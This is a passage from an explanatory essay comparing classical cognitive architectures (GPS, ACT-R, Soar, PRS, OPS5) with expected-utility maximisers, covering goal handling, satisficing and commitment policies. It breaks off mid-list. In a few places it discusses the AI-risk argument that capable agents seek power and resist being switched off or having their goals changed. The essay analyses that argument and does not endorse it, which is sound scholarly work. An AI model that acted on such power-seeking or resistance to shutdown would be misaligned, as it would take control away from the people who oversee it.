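# How Classical Cognitive Architectures Controlled Behaviour, and Whether Expected-Utility Risk Arguments Apply to Them

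## Cognitive architectures and expected-utility maximisers: the basic ideas

A cognitive architecture is the fixed part of a general-purpose artificial mind. It consists of the mind's memories, the form in which they hold information, and the processes that work on them whatever the task. Researchers have built such systems since the late 1950s, some to model how people think, others to control robots, characters in computer games and agents in large simulations. An expected-utility maximiser, a concept from economics and philosophy, is an agent that gives every possible outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI start from such an agent. Cognitive architectures were also serious attempts at general intelligence, but the best known choose their actions in other ways.

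### What an architecture fixes

A cognitive architecture is the part of an agent that stays the same when the task changes. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, includes in it the agent's memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces. The two oldest and most widely used examples are ACT-R, which psychologists use mainly to model human behaviour, and Soar, which Laird helped to create as a basis for AI agents. Everything specific to a task is stored in the memories as knowledge. Someone who wants a Soar agent to stack blocks writes rules about blocks and doesn't change the underlying C and C++ code, which is the same for every Soar agent (Laird, 2022, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*). Learning also adds to the memories, but it doesn't change the modules or the connections between them.

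It is easy to mistake a feature of one agent for a feature of its architecture. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) point out in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* that Rosie, an agent that runs on Soar, has a perceptual system for physical sensors, while Soar itself has none. The same distinction applies to goals. If a Soar agent is trying to build a tower, that goal came from knowledge that somebody loaded or that the agent acquired, not from Soar itself.

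Three kinds of memory matter for what follows. Working memory holds the agent's current situation, goals and intermediate results. Procedural memory holds know-how, usually as production rules, if-then rules that can fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory. Declarative memory is the long-term store of facts and experiences, which affect action only after they enter working memory.

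### One cycle, with three rules

For example, a household robot's working memory might contain four items: the goal is tea, the kettle is empty, the kettle is off, and the doorbell is silent. Its procedural memory might contain three rules.

1. *Fill*: if the goal is tea and the kettle is empty, fill the kettle.
2. *Boil*: if the goal is tea, the kettle is full and the kettle is off, switch it on.
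3. *Answer*: if the doorbell is ringing, go and open the door.

On the first cycle, the architecture compares all three rules with working memory and finds that only *Fill* matches. The rule fires, the robot fills the kettle, and perception updates working memory to show a full kettle. Then the doorbell rings. On the second cycle, both *Boil* and *Answer* match, but the robot can do only one of them, so the architecture needs a procedure for choosing between them, called conflict resolution. Suppose each rule has a rule utility, a number that biases its selection, and that *Boil* has 3 and *Answer* has 5. The robot goes to the door. Once the bell is silent, only *Boil* matches, and it fires on the third cycle. On the fourth cycle, no rule matches. A simple production system stops there, whereas Soar registers an impasse, meaning that its available knowledge does not settle what to do next,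 and sets up a subproblem to deal with it.

A loop of matching, choosing and acting controls everything the robot does. The robot never lists what might happen if it ignored the bell, assigns a probability to each possibility, or compares the value of an open door with that of hot water. The 5 is attached to a rule, and the robot's memory contains no rating of how good any state of the kitchen would be.

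ACT-R works much like the example, since it selects a single rule by combining the degree of match with the rule's utility. Soar divides the job among many rules. Some fire in parallel to propose and evaluate operators (its units of action or reasoning). A fixed decision procedure then selects one operator, and the rules that apply it fire. In models of people, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Neither architecture has a separate planning module, so any plan comes from a long run of these small steps.

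### From Newell and Simon to the Common Model

The history of classical cognitive architectures begins with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) with J. C. Shaw in the late 1950s. GPS separated its general method from the description of each problem. It compared the present state with the desired one and looked for an operator that would reduce the difference. By the early 1970s, Newell and Simon were writing their models of human problem solving as production systems. In 1973 Newell complained that psychology was accumulating experiments without a unifying theory, and he urged his colleagues to build complete processing models. John Anderson used production rules in his ACT theories, which later developed into ACT-R. Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built Soar in the early 1980s. A few years later, researchers at SRI International designed the Procedural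 Reasoning System (PRS) for agents that have to act while their environment changes. In the 1990s Ron Sun began CLARION, which combines explicit rules with neural networks.

Simon's work, which these systems build on, complicates any reading of them as utility maximisers. He spent much of his career arguing that people search until they find an option that is good enough, rather than maximising.

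By 2017 ACT-R, Soar and a newer architecture called Sigma looked similar enough for Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom to write down what they shared as the Standard Model of the Mind, later renamed the Common Model of Cognition. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) describes the model as abstract, radically incomplete and not directly executable, because it includes only what the community agrees a humanlike mind must have. By mid-2025 it contained sixteen assumptions, according to *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025). These include that processing runs in parallel within and across modules while behaviour stays sequential, and that complex behaviour such as planning arises from sequences of cycles. There was still no consensus on emotion or on metacognition (reasoning about one's own reasoning), so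 researchers seem to agree more about how an agent chooses its next step than about what motivates it.

In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord object that the Common Model has a glaring omission and that its standard of evidence for convergence is too low. The second objection has some merit, because ACT-R and Soar both descend from the production systems of the 1970s and may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to how minds work. But this counts against the Common Model as a theory of people. The model can still describe how these artificial agents select actions, because they share a design whether or not human minds work the same way.

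### How far a few architectures stand for the field

Kotseruba and Tsotsos report an estimate of about three hundred cognitive architectures, at least a third of them active when they wrote. They charted 195 that appear across 17 surveys, online catalogues and search results. ACT-R, Soar and CLARION are among the few that appear in most of these sources, while most of the others get a brief entry in a catalogue. They then kept 84, mostly implemented systems with at least one practical use and several peer-reviewed papers describing them. Of these, 49 were still under development in 2016. The 84 include PRS, a general toolkit for building agents out of beliefs, desires and intentions, although Laird, according to the survey, would not count such toolkits as architectures. GPS predates the forty years under review.

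Five systems can reasonably represent the three hundred because they cover most of the ways of choosing an action that Kotseruba and Tsotsos found. Some architectures plan a sequence of steps in advance, as PRS does by breaking tasks into smaller tasks. Others choose among the options available at the moment. The survey distinguishes three criteria for this choice: relevance (whether the action fits the situation), utility, and affect, which includes emotions, drives and personality. Soar and ACT-R select by relevance. Soar and CLARION also adjust an action's utility according to how well it has done before, and CLARION adds drives and personality types that bias the choice.

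The five do not include emergent architectures, which are built from neuron-like units. In many of these, the options compete until the one with the strongest input suppresses the others. Emergent architectures are a fairly small part of the survey, but conclusions about rules do not automatically apply to them. Kotseruba and Tsotsos excluded deep learning because they judged that in 2016 its methods mainly solved separate practical problems and offered no unified framework. That judgement is now dated, and today's learned agents need to be examined separately.

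The survey defines the utility of an action as its expected contribution to the current goal, which differs from what decision theorists mean by "utility".

### Expected utility

In decision theory, utility belongs to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory into three components: a function *u* that assigns a real number to each outcome, a function that assigns probabilities to events, and a rule for combining them. For a lottery *L* that pays prizes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the rule is

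EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ),

and an agent that follows the theory ranks lotteries by this sum.

Suppose a lottery pays 100 dollars with probability 0.5, 300 dollars with probability 0.3 and 200 dollars with probability 0.2. The average payout is 50 + 90 + 40 = 180 dollars. Suppose also that an agent's utility is the square root of the sum it receives, so that each further dollar matters a little less to it. The expected utility of the lottery is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 17.32 + 0.2 × 14.14, or about 13.02. A certain 180 dollars has a utility of about 13.42, so the agent prefers it to the lottery. The agent would still choose the lottery over a certain 160 dollars, which has a utility of about 12.65, and it is indifferent between the lottery and a certain sum of just under 170 dollars. An agent that maximises expected utility can therefore be cautious about money, and can care about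 things other than money, because *u* can rank outcomes in any way.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used four axioms to explain why an agent's preferences should take this form. In the notation used here, A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them, and {A, p; B, 1−p} is a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A, B and C may themselves be lotteries.

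- *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two options: A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- *Transitivity.* Its rankings do not run in circles: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity.* Some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as the one in between: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a p between 0 and 1 such that B ∼ {A, p; C, 1−p}.
- *Independence.* Mixing the same third option into both sides changes nothing: for any C and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if {A, p; C, 1−p} ≽ {B, p; C, 1−p}.

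They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries obey all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected *u*. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ.

The construction gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every other outcome is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then has a utility of 3/4. Independence lets us replace each prize in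 a complicated lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and a higher chance is better.

Each axiom has critics. The most famous counterexample is to independence, and the French economist Maurice Allais devised it in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a sure 2,400 dollars to a gamble that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. The same people prefer a gamble that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets to one that pays 2,400 on 34, where both pay nothing otherwise. No utility function fits both choices because, with u(0) set at 0, the first requires 0.34·u(2400) > 0.33·u(2500) and the second requires the reverse. Yet not everyone considers people who choose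 this way irrational.

Continuity implies that one would accept some small risk of death for ten dollars. Many people find that unacceptable, yet they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, which carries such a risk. Transitivity has a more practical defence, the money pump, in which a trader leads an agent with circular preferences through a series of swaps that leaves it poorer.

Whether an agent's preferences are complete depends on what counts as a preference. If a preference is a judgement, an agent may simply have none between two very different goods. If it is only a record of what the agent picks, completeness is guaranteed, because the agent always ends up doing something. Both readings are possible for a cognitive architecture. When two operators tie in Soar and the agent's knowledge cannot separate them, we can say the agent has no preference yet, or wait to see which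 operator is selected and call that its preference.

### Three things called "maximising utility"

The theorem derives a utility function from an agent's preferences. It does not imply that the agent stores the function, consults it or was built around it. Decision theorists disagree about whether utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or only a convenient way of writing preferences down. The term is even more ambiguous in discussions of AI, where it can also mean the reward used in training, so it helps to give each meaning its own name.

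An *explicit maximiser* represents a utility function over outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected utility. One example is a program that stores a table of prizes, utilities and probabilities, calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the largest. A programmer can write it in an afternoon, with no training. If its arithmetic is right, its choices fit the utility function in the table. But real programs take shortcuts, which can make their choices inconsistent with any utility function. Suppose the program saves time by ignoring any prize with a probability below 5 per cent. It prefers 100 dollars to nothing, yet it is indifferent between nothing and a 4 per cent chance of 100 dollars, which violates the independence axiom. Its choices therefore fit neither the utility function it stores nor any other utility function over those prizes.

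A system is a *representable maximiser* if some utility function describes its choices, whatever happens inside it. A long lookup table that copies every choice of the error-free program therefore qualifies, even though it contains no utilities or probabilities and has no reward in its history. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* reports AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's observation that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function, even that of a creature that just twitches. Such a function gives a value of 1 to every history of the world in which the creature twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to all the others.

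The trick also works for the tea-making robot, and for a stone. Calling an agent "representable" is therefore informative only once we have specified what counts as an outcome. An agent can fail the test if the outcomes are sums of money or states of a kitchen, as the corner-cutting program does, but nothing can fail it if the outcomes are whole histories of the world. Shah concludes that fitting a utility function to a system does not make it goal-directed. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts the logic but argues that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

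A *reward-trained agent* is one that a reward signal shaped during training. We can't infer from this alone what the agent now represents or pursues. For example, suppose a small neural network sees two objects and picks one. Its trainers reward it for picking B over A and C over B, but never show it A and C together. When they test that pair after training, it picks A. No utility function over the three objects fits these choices, because it would have to rank B above A, C above B, and A above C. The network also makes its choices without storing utilities, using weights that turn a pair of inputs into a choice.

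ACT-R and Soar can also update utilities from reward by temporal-difference learning, a standard method for passing credit back to earlier steps. Laird adds that an agent's own rules cannot read or directly change these utilities. An ACT-R agent that has learned this way has utilities and a history of reward, but still has no utility function over outcomes to reason with.

The argument that expected-utility maximisers are dangerous uses more than one of these senses. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay that disputes the argument, outlines it as follows: sufficiently advanced agents will avoid strategies that are worse than some available alternative, so they will be representable as maximising expected utility, and such agents are likely to seek power and resources and to resist being switched off. The middle step requires only that a utility function fit the agent's choices, but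 the behaviour in the last step seems more like that of an agent that has an aim and calculates how to reach it. Which of these steps hold for an agent that matches rules against working memory, and which hold for the learned agents of 2026, which were shaped by reward and whose inner workings nobody wrote?

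## Goals and intentions: how they were stored, adopted and dropped

The argument that capable agents will seek power assumes that they have aims which power would help them reach. Every classical architecture had something its designers called a goal, but they used the word for very different things. In GPS a goal was, in effect, a difference to remove. In ACT-R it was an item in memory, and in Soar it could be just a rule that tests for success. PRS added intentions, which were plans the agent had committed to. An expected-utility maximiser needs none of these, because its ranking of outcomes already guides its choices. How close an architecture comes to such a maximiser depends on where its goals come from, what ends them, and whether anything in it ranks all outcomes.

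### GPS: a difference to remove

GPS used means-ends analysis, which means it looked for an operator to reduce the difference between the present state and the desired one. If the operator did not quite fit the present state, GPS adopted a new goal of changing the state until it did. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) follows one version of the program through a small logic problem, turning R · (¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P) · R. Here · means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⊃ means "implies". The program can rewrite an expression only by fixed rules.

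Goal 1 is to transform the first expression into the second. GPS compares the two and finds R on the left in one and on the right in the other, so it creates goal 2, to reduce this difference in position. It then consults a *table of connections*, which lists the rules that can help with each type of difference. The programmers supplied this table along with the rules of logic. For position, it lists a rule that swaps the two sides. The "or" form of the rule does not fit because the expression is joined by "and", so GPS creates goal 3, to apply the "and" form. The rule works, which achieves goals 3 and 2. GPS then creates goal 4, to transform the new expression into the target, and repeats the procedure.

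| Expression | Difference from the target | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R · (¬P ⊃ Q) | R is on the wrong side | A · B becomes B · A | (¬P ⊃ Q) · R |
| (¬P ⊃ Q) · R | the left part has ⊃ instead of ∨ | A ⊃ B becomes ¬A ∨ B | (P ∨ Q) · R |
| (P ∨ Q) · R | P and Q are in the wrong order | A ∨ B becomes B ∨ A | (Q ∨ P) · R |

The second rule produces ¬¬P, which is the same as P. Each row requires three goals: one to transform an expression, one to reduce a difference and one to apply a rule. Goal 10 is to transform the last result into the target. There is no difference between them, so goal 10 succeeds, which completes goals 7, 4 and 1 in turn.

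Every rule that GPS tried to apply in this example fitted at the first attempt, but often a rule does not. GPS rejects a rule at once if its main connective differs from that of the expression, as it did with the "or" form of the swap. A rule that passes this check may still not fit when GPS matches it to the expression in detail. GPS then sets up a further goal to remove the mismatch, and that goal may need others, so a single problem grows into a tree of goals.

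The experimenter supplies the goal at the top of the tree, and GPS derives all the others from it. GPS cannot adopt a goal unconnected with the problem. It stops pursuing a goal when it achieves it, runs out of methods for it, or reaches a limit on effort or tree depth.

GPS also rejects subgoals that it rates as too difficult. Newell reasoned that a subgoal should be easier than the goal it serves, since it covers only part of the problem. Before working on a difference, GPS compares it with an earlier one and normally proceeds only if the new one is easier. In the example, changing a connective inside one part counts as easier than swapping the two halves of the whole expression. Newell tried three ways of scoring difficulty and found none appreciably better. If GPS gets stuck, it can return to a rejected goal and try it.

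This ordering is the nearest thing in GPS to a utility function, but it ranks obstacles. It is a guess at how much work remains and doesn't measure how good a proof is. GPS stops at the first proof unless someone makes it continue, in which case it can look for a second by retrying a goal it has already achieved.

### Satisficing as a stopping rule

Simon called choosing the first option that is good enough *satisficing*. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches the level. It lowers the level if option after option falls short, and raises it if good options are easy to find. In GPS the level is fixed, because an expression either matches the target or does not.

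Suppose someone is selling a house. Each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 200,000 and 300,000 dollars, and waiting for each offer costs 2,000. A seller who takes the first offer of at least 250,000 will wait for two offers on average and sell for about 275,000, which leaves 271,000 after waiting costs. The seller can follow this rule without knowing any probabilities or deciding how much better 290,000 is than 260,000.

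A seller who knows the odds and wants as much money as possible would also use a cut-off, but would set it at 280,000. At that price, the next offer has a one in five chance of being higher, and would then be 10,000 higher on average, so the expected gain from waiting equals the 2,000 that waiting costs. On average, this seller waits for five offers and ends up with 280,000 after costs. A third seller who picked 280,000 without calculating anything, because a neighbour had used it, would behave exactly like the second and would be a representable maximiser of money.

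We therefore can't tell from a stopping rule alone whether the agent using it is a maximiser. Satisficing requires much less of an agent than maximising does, since the agent only has to test whether an option is good enough. The rule limits how long the agent searches but not what it may do, so the first option to pass the test could be a drastic one.

### ACT-R: from a goal stack to ordinary memory

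A GPS goal took up 100 to 150 words of computer memory and never faded. Earlier versions of ACT-R also stored goals in a way that ruled out forgetting them, although ACT-R is mainly a model of people, who often forget what they were about to do.

Classical cognitive architectures stored goals in a *stack*, a list in which only the top item is accessible. A new subgoal goes on top and takes control of behaviour. When the agent achieves it, the subgoal comes off and the goal underneath takes over. The standard illustration is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a pile of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving disc 4, the largest, to peg C requires moving disc 3 to B, which requires moving disc 2 to C, which requires moving disc 1 to B. A stack stores these goals in the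 order in which they arise and returns them in reverse, which is the order in which the player must achieve them.

A goal stack retrieves goals perfectly and without effort. *Memory for Goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 1999) contrasts this with psychological evidence that people leave the original in the photocopier after making a copy, or work through the parts of a sum in their own order. Altmann and Trafton considered the stack a useful programming device but a poor theory of the mind. Researchers had adopted it to study how people break problems down without also having to explain how they remember the parts. Others then took it as evidence that goals have a special place in memory.

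Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, tested the alternative by switching off ACT-R's stack and storing goals in the same memory as everything else. In their model, the most active goal in memory controls behaviour. The activation *m* of a goal is

m = ln(n / √T),

where *n* is the number of times the agent has retrieved the goal and *T* is the time since it formed the goal. Suppose the agent forms a goal and rehearses it ten times in one second. Its activation is then ln 10, or about 2.3. If the agent does not retrieve it again, its activation after nine seconds is ln(10/3), or about 1.2. A newer goal that has just had its own second of rehearsal is at 2.3, so it takes control.

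Random noise can briefly make the old goal more active than the new one. Otherwise the old goal can return only if a cue adds more than 1.1 to its activation. In the Tower of Hanoi, the discs serve as cues. A player who looked at disc 3 when deciding where it should go is reminded of that decision when the disc is later uncovered. But a goal that the agent rehearses too much will interfere with later ones.

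Altmann and Trafton compared the model with data from an earlier experiment, in which people solved the puzzle on a computer and were guided towards the strategy described above. On four-disc problems, people took 9.7 seconds to make the first move, 6.6 seconds for the ninth and 5.4 for the thirteenth, and roughly two to three seconds for each of the others. According to the model, the long pauses are the time people need to form and rehearse a plan, which gets shorter as the large discs reach their final places. The model accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the times on four-disc problems and 95 per cent on five-disc problems. Disabling its ability to retrieve old goals reduced the second figure to 52 per cent.

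That is a close fit, but a model with a stack fits the times equally well. Unlike Altmann and Trafton's model, the stack model never makes errors, so it always finishes in the minimum number of moves, which is 15 for four discs and 31 for five. Altmann and Trafton kept the settings they had chosen to fit the times, and their model predicted averages of 17.7 and 50.6 moves. People averaged 19.2 and 53.5.

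Both predictions are within 10 per cent of what people did, but this makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the totals include the 15 or 31 moves that every solution needs. The model predicted 2.7 unnecessary moves where people made 4.2, and 19.6 where they made 22.5. It still reproduces the steep rise in errors when the puzzle gains a disc, whereas the stack model predicts no errors.

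ACT-R's own designers also had doubts about the stack. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004), by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, describes ACT-R 5.0, which has a *goal buffer* that holds a single item. The current goal determines what a person does when the surroundings allow several actions. Someone who sees the numbers 64 and 36, for example, could add them, subtract them or dial them on a phone. If an unfinished goal is no longer in the buffer, the system has to retrieve it from memory like any other fact. Even a single buffer may be too simple. When people in a brain scanner solved the Tower of Hanoi, activity in three separate regions depended on how many subgoals they had to set, and Anderson and colleagues left open whether several modules share the buffer's role.

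An ACT-R model gets its main goal from the task that the researcher sets, and its rules create the subgoals. The agent may achieve a goal, but a goal can also lose the competition for control without the agent deciding to give it up. That is a weak basis for the single-minded pursuit that the risk arguments describe. ACT-R has this weakness by design, because people have it, but an engineer who wanted a reliable agent could store its goals on a disk. ACT-R 5.0 also gives the current goal a value that affects which rule it selects, but this is one number for achieving a goal that the agent already has, not a ranking of outcomes.

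### Soar: a goal may be only a test

The Soar manual defines a goal as a desired outcome of problem solving. Soar has no special structure in which an agent must describe its task goals, and the manual gives programmers two ways to express them. An explicit goal is a description in working memory, which general rules compare with the current state. An implicit goal exists only in a rule that detects success by checking for particular features.

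The manual's example program uses an implicit goal. Three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table, and the task is to build a tower with A at the top and C at the bottom. Rules propose all the legal moves. There are six at the start, because each block can go on either of the other two. Nothing in the program favours any of the six, so Soar picks one at random. A single rule detects the finished tower and halts the program.

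If Soar keeps picking at random, it has a one in six chance of moving B onto C first. It then has three legal moves, one of which puts A on B, so on average it builds the tower in the minimum two moves once in 18 runs. In the other runs it moves among the 13 possible arrangements of the blocks until it reaches the right one by chance.

The program's working memory contains no description of a tower until one exists, and nothing guides the moves towards it. Someone who watched only the endings of these runs might still conclude that the program was striving for a tower, because every run that finishes ends with one. With an explicit goal, other rules could use the description, for example to favour moves that put a block in its final place. The programmer could also change the task by changing the description, without changing the rules. The manual describes explicit goals as preferable for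 many purposes but notes that some goals are hard to describe in this way. Reading a Soar agent's working memory will therefore not always reveal what the agent is for.

Soar itself creates one type of goal, which is to resolve an impasse. These goals can pile up. ACT-R had to clear its stack one goal at a time from the top, but Soar can remove an older goal together with all the newer ones that depend on it, as Altmann and Trafton explain in their 1999 paper. For example, if somebody else finishes the tower, a Soar agent no longer needs to work out how to move block B.

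All of these goals divide situations into those in which the agent has finished and those in which it has not. Soar can also run rules that rank unfinished towers, or even calculate expected utilities, if a programmer adds them, but it works without them.

### Intentions in PRS and its relatives

None of these designs gives much guidance on when an agent should stick to a plan in a changing world. The philosopher Michael Bratman addressed this question for people in a 1987 book. He argued that an intention is a partial plan that the agent has committed itself to carrying out, which makes it more than the combination of beliefs and desires that many philosophers had taken it to be. On the older view, I intend to catch the nine o'clock train if I want to be in town and believe that the train will get me there.

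Michael Bratman gave intentions three roles. First, they set problems. If I intend to catch a train, I have to work out how to get to the station. Second, they rule out conflicting options. If a meeting at nine would make me miss the train, I turn it down without weighing it against the trip. Third, they make me track my progress and try again when something fails. If I miss the bus to the station, I look for a taxi. Cohen and Levesque (1990) formalised these roles in logic in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* by specifying when an agent may drop its goals.

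Agents built on this account have separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, hence the name BDI. PRS was one of the first. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe the loop that drives such an agent:

1. Read the queue of new events and generate a list of options.
2. Deliberate, which means choosing some of the options.
3. Add the chosen options to the intentions.
4. If an intention calls for a simple action now, carry it out.
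5. Add any new events from outside to the queue.
6. Drop desires and intentions that the agent has fulfilled.
7. Drop desires and intentions that have become impossible.

The idealised loop is too slow for real use because the agent would have to work out everything that follows from its beliefs. Rao and Georgeff therefore present a simplified version of PRS in which the options come from a library of ready-made plans. Each plan has a trigger, a precondition, and a body of actions and subgoals. When the agent adopts a plan, the plan becomes an intention, and the agent stacks plans for its subgoals on top of it. An agent can have several stacks at once, some running and others suspended.

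If we rebuilt the tea-making robot in this way, a request for tea would trigger a plan with two subgoals, to fill the kettle and to boil it. If the doorbell rang halfway through, it would trigger another plan and start a second stack. The robot could suspend the tea, open the door and then resume at the step it had reached. The PRS version would go back to the kettle because it still had an unfinished intention, whereas the three-rule version did so only because the contents of its working memory happened to match the *Boil* rule again.

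Goals in PRS therefore come from requests and other events, through plans that people wrote. The agent's desires may conflict. An air-traffic system, for example, might be told to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and maximise runway use, when it can't do all three. The agent's intentions are the desires it has settled on pursuing.

### Where the utilities went

BDI agents are more closely connected to expected utility than the other designs are, because Rao and Georgeff base them on decision theory. They start with a decision tree, which shows the agent's choices, the chance events that may follow, and the probability and payoff of each result. They turn the probabilities into beliefs and the payoffs into desires, and the best course of action becomes the intention. Up to this point, the agent can choose by maximising expected utility.

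They then consider agents that lack good estimates of probabilities and payoffs, and reduce every number to 0 or 1. The agent either believes something or doesn't, and either desires it or doesn't. An agent that desires both tea and an open door can therefore no longer represent how much more it wants one than the other, or whether a small chance of the first is worth giving up the second.

The logic also separates what an agent intends from what it expects. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, use the example of a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts. The patient need not intend the pain or have it as a goal. By contrast, an expected-utility maximiser evaluates the whole outcome, including both the filling and the pain. A BDI agent considers a side effect only if its desires, plans or deliberation rules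 refer to it.

But the loop's second step, deliberation, can use any method, so a designer can put some numerical calculation back. In OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, up to 70 or 80 agents ran at the same time, one for each arriving aircraft and several for overall coordination. The sequencer agent used a cost function to find the best landing order. The aircraft agents did not compare trajectories by fuel use, because the programmers had ranked them in advance and put only the most fuel-efficient ones in the plan library.

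The only outcomes the sequencer ranks are landing orders, and it ranks them only when choosing one. It then keeps to that order until it believes that all the aircraft have landed in that order or that the next one can't arrive on time. Rao and Georgeff point out that classical decision theory would require the sequencer to work out the whole sequence again whenever the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still land on schedule.

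### Three kinds of commitment

How long should an agent keep an intention? In their 1991 paper, Rao and Georgeff define three policies by the condition that releases the agent. For an intention to bring about φ, they are:

- *Blind commitment*: keep the intention until BEL(φ).
- *Single-minded commitment*: keep it until BEL(φ) or ¬BEL(optional ◇φ).
- *Open-minded commitment*: keep it until BEL(φ) or ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ).

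BEL(φ) means the agent believes φ, and GOAL(φ) means it has φ as a goal. The symbol ◇ means "at some time", and "optional" means φ happens in at least one possible future. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops it when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent drops it when success is no longer among its goals.

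Suppose a robot intends to deliver a parcel to room 5. If a fire destroys the room, a blindly committed robot keeps trying, while a single-minded one gives up as soon as it learns of the fire. If the room is fine but the recipient cancels the order, an open-minded robot can drop the goal and, with it, the intention to deliver. A single-minded robot carries on because the delivery is still possible.

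A further axiom requires an agent to drop every intention eventually. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only by believing that it has succeeded, so the logic guarantees that it will eventually believe this, but not that the belief is true. Rao and Georgeff can guarantee actual success only by also assuming that the agent's beliefs are correct, and they admit that real agents often can't meet this assumption. The axiom also applies to goals of keeping something as it is, such as maintaining a steady temperature, although they note that a designer could exempt these.

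The designer can choose a different policy for each application or mix them, for example by making an agent open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means. These policies matter for arguments about AI risk because an agent that resists having its goals changed resembles a blindly committed one. In a BDI system, blind commitment is an option the designer can select, and nothing in the architecture makes it the default. The sequencer in OASIS used the single-minded policy.

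### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Whether commitment helps an agent is partly an experimental question. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulated robot in a simulated world that changes unpredictably. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and the world, and Pollack and Ringuette expected that the best way for an agent to manage its reasoning would depend on its world.

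David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version the next year. Their robot scored points by reaching holes that opened and closed on a grid. They compared *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering it, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed sooner that a plan had become pointless or that a better hole had opened. Performance also depended on how much information the agent had and how reliably its actions worked.

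For example, suppose a hole is eight steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and planning takes two. A bold agent, which plans only once, arrives after 10 units, while a cautious agent, which plans before every step, takes 24. If the hole closes after 15 units, only the bold agent scores. But if it closes after 4, the bold agent has taken two steps and still walks the remaining six, whereas the cautious agent finds out the next time it plans. If planning took no time, both would arrive after eight units.

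Ideally, an agent would reconsider its plan only when that would lead it to change the plan, but it usually can't tell when this is the case without reconsidering. Rao and Georgeff (1995) use the Tileworld results to support a compromise in which an agent that can detect significant changes immediately can keep to its plan until it detects one. The designer then has to decide in advance which changes are significant.

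We can fairly describe an experimenter's choice between bold and cautious agents as expected-utility maximisation, since the best policy is the one with the highest expected score once we account for time spent thinking. But a bold agent walking towards a hole does not compare its boldness with the alternatives, and it will stay bold if the world speeds up, unless someone changes the setting or gives it a way to learn.

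## Choosing the next step by rules and symbolic preferences

An agent that has adopted a goal still has to choose its next step, usually from several options. OPS5, a language for writing production systems, chooses between rules by comparing how recent the facts they match are and how detailed their conditions are. In Soar, rules produce recommendations about operators, and the architecture sets up a subproblem when these recommendations don't settle the choice. Neither system needs a number for how good an outcome would be.

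### OPS5: the newest facts first

Charles Forgy developed OPS5 at Carnegie Mellon University around 1980. On each cycle it compares its rules with working memory and collects the matches in a *conflict set*. Each match, called an *instantiation*, is a rule together with the facts that satisfy it, so a rule about parcels appears twice if there are two parcels. OPS5 then fires one instantiation. Every fact has a numeric time tag, which is higher for newer facts.

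OPS5 offers two strategies for conflict resolution. The simpler one, LEX, applies these tests in order until one instantiation remains:

1. *Refraction*: discard any instantiation that has already fired.
2. *Recency*: compare the newest fact in each instantiation, then the second newest, and so on. The instantiation with the newer fact wins, and one that runs out of facts loses.
3. *Specificity*: prefer the rule whose conditions make more tests.
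4. *Arbitrary choice*: pick any of those that remain.

The other strategy, MEA (for means-ends analysis), adds a test after refraction. It compares the facts that match each rule's first condition and keeps only the instantiations with the newest such fact. Programmers who use MEA write the current task as the first condition, which keeps the system on the task it took up most recently.

A delivery robot shows the difference. Its working memory contains four facts, numbered by time tag:

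1. One task is to stay charged.
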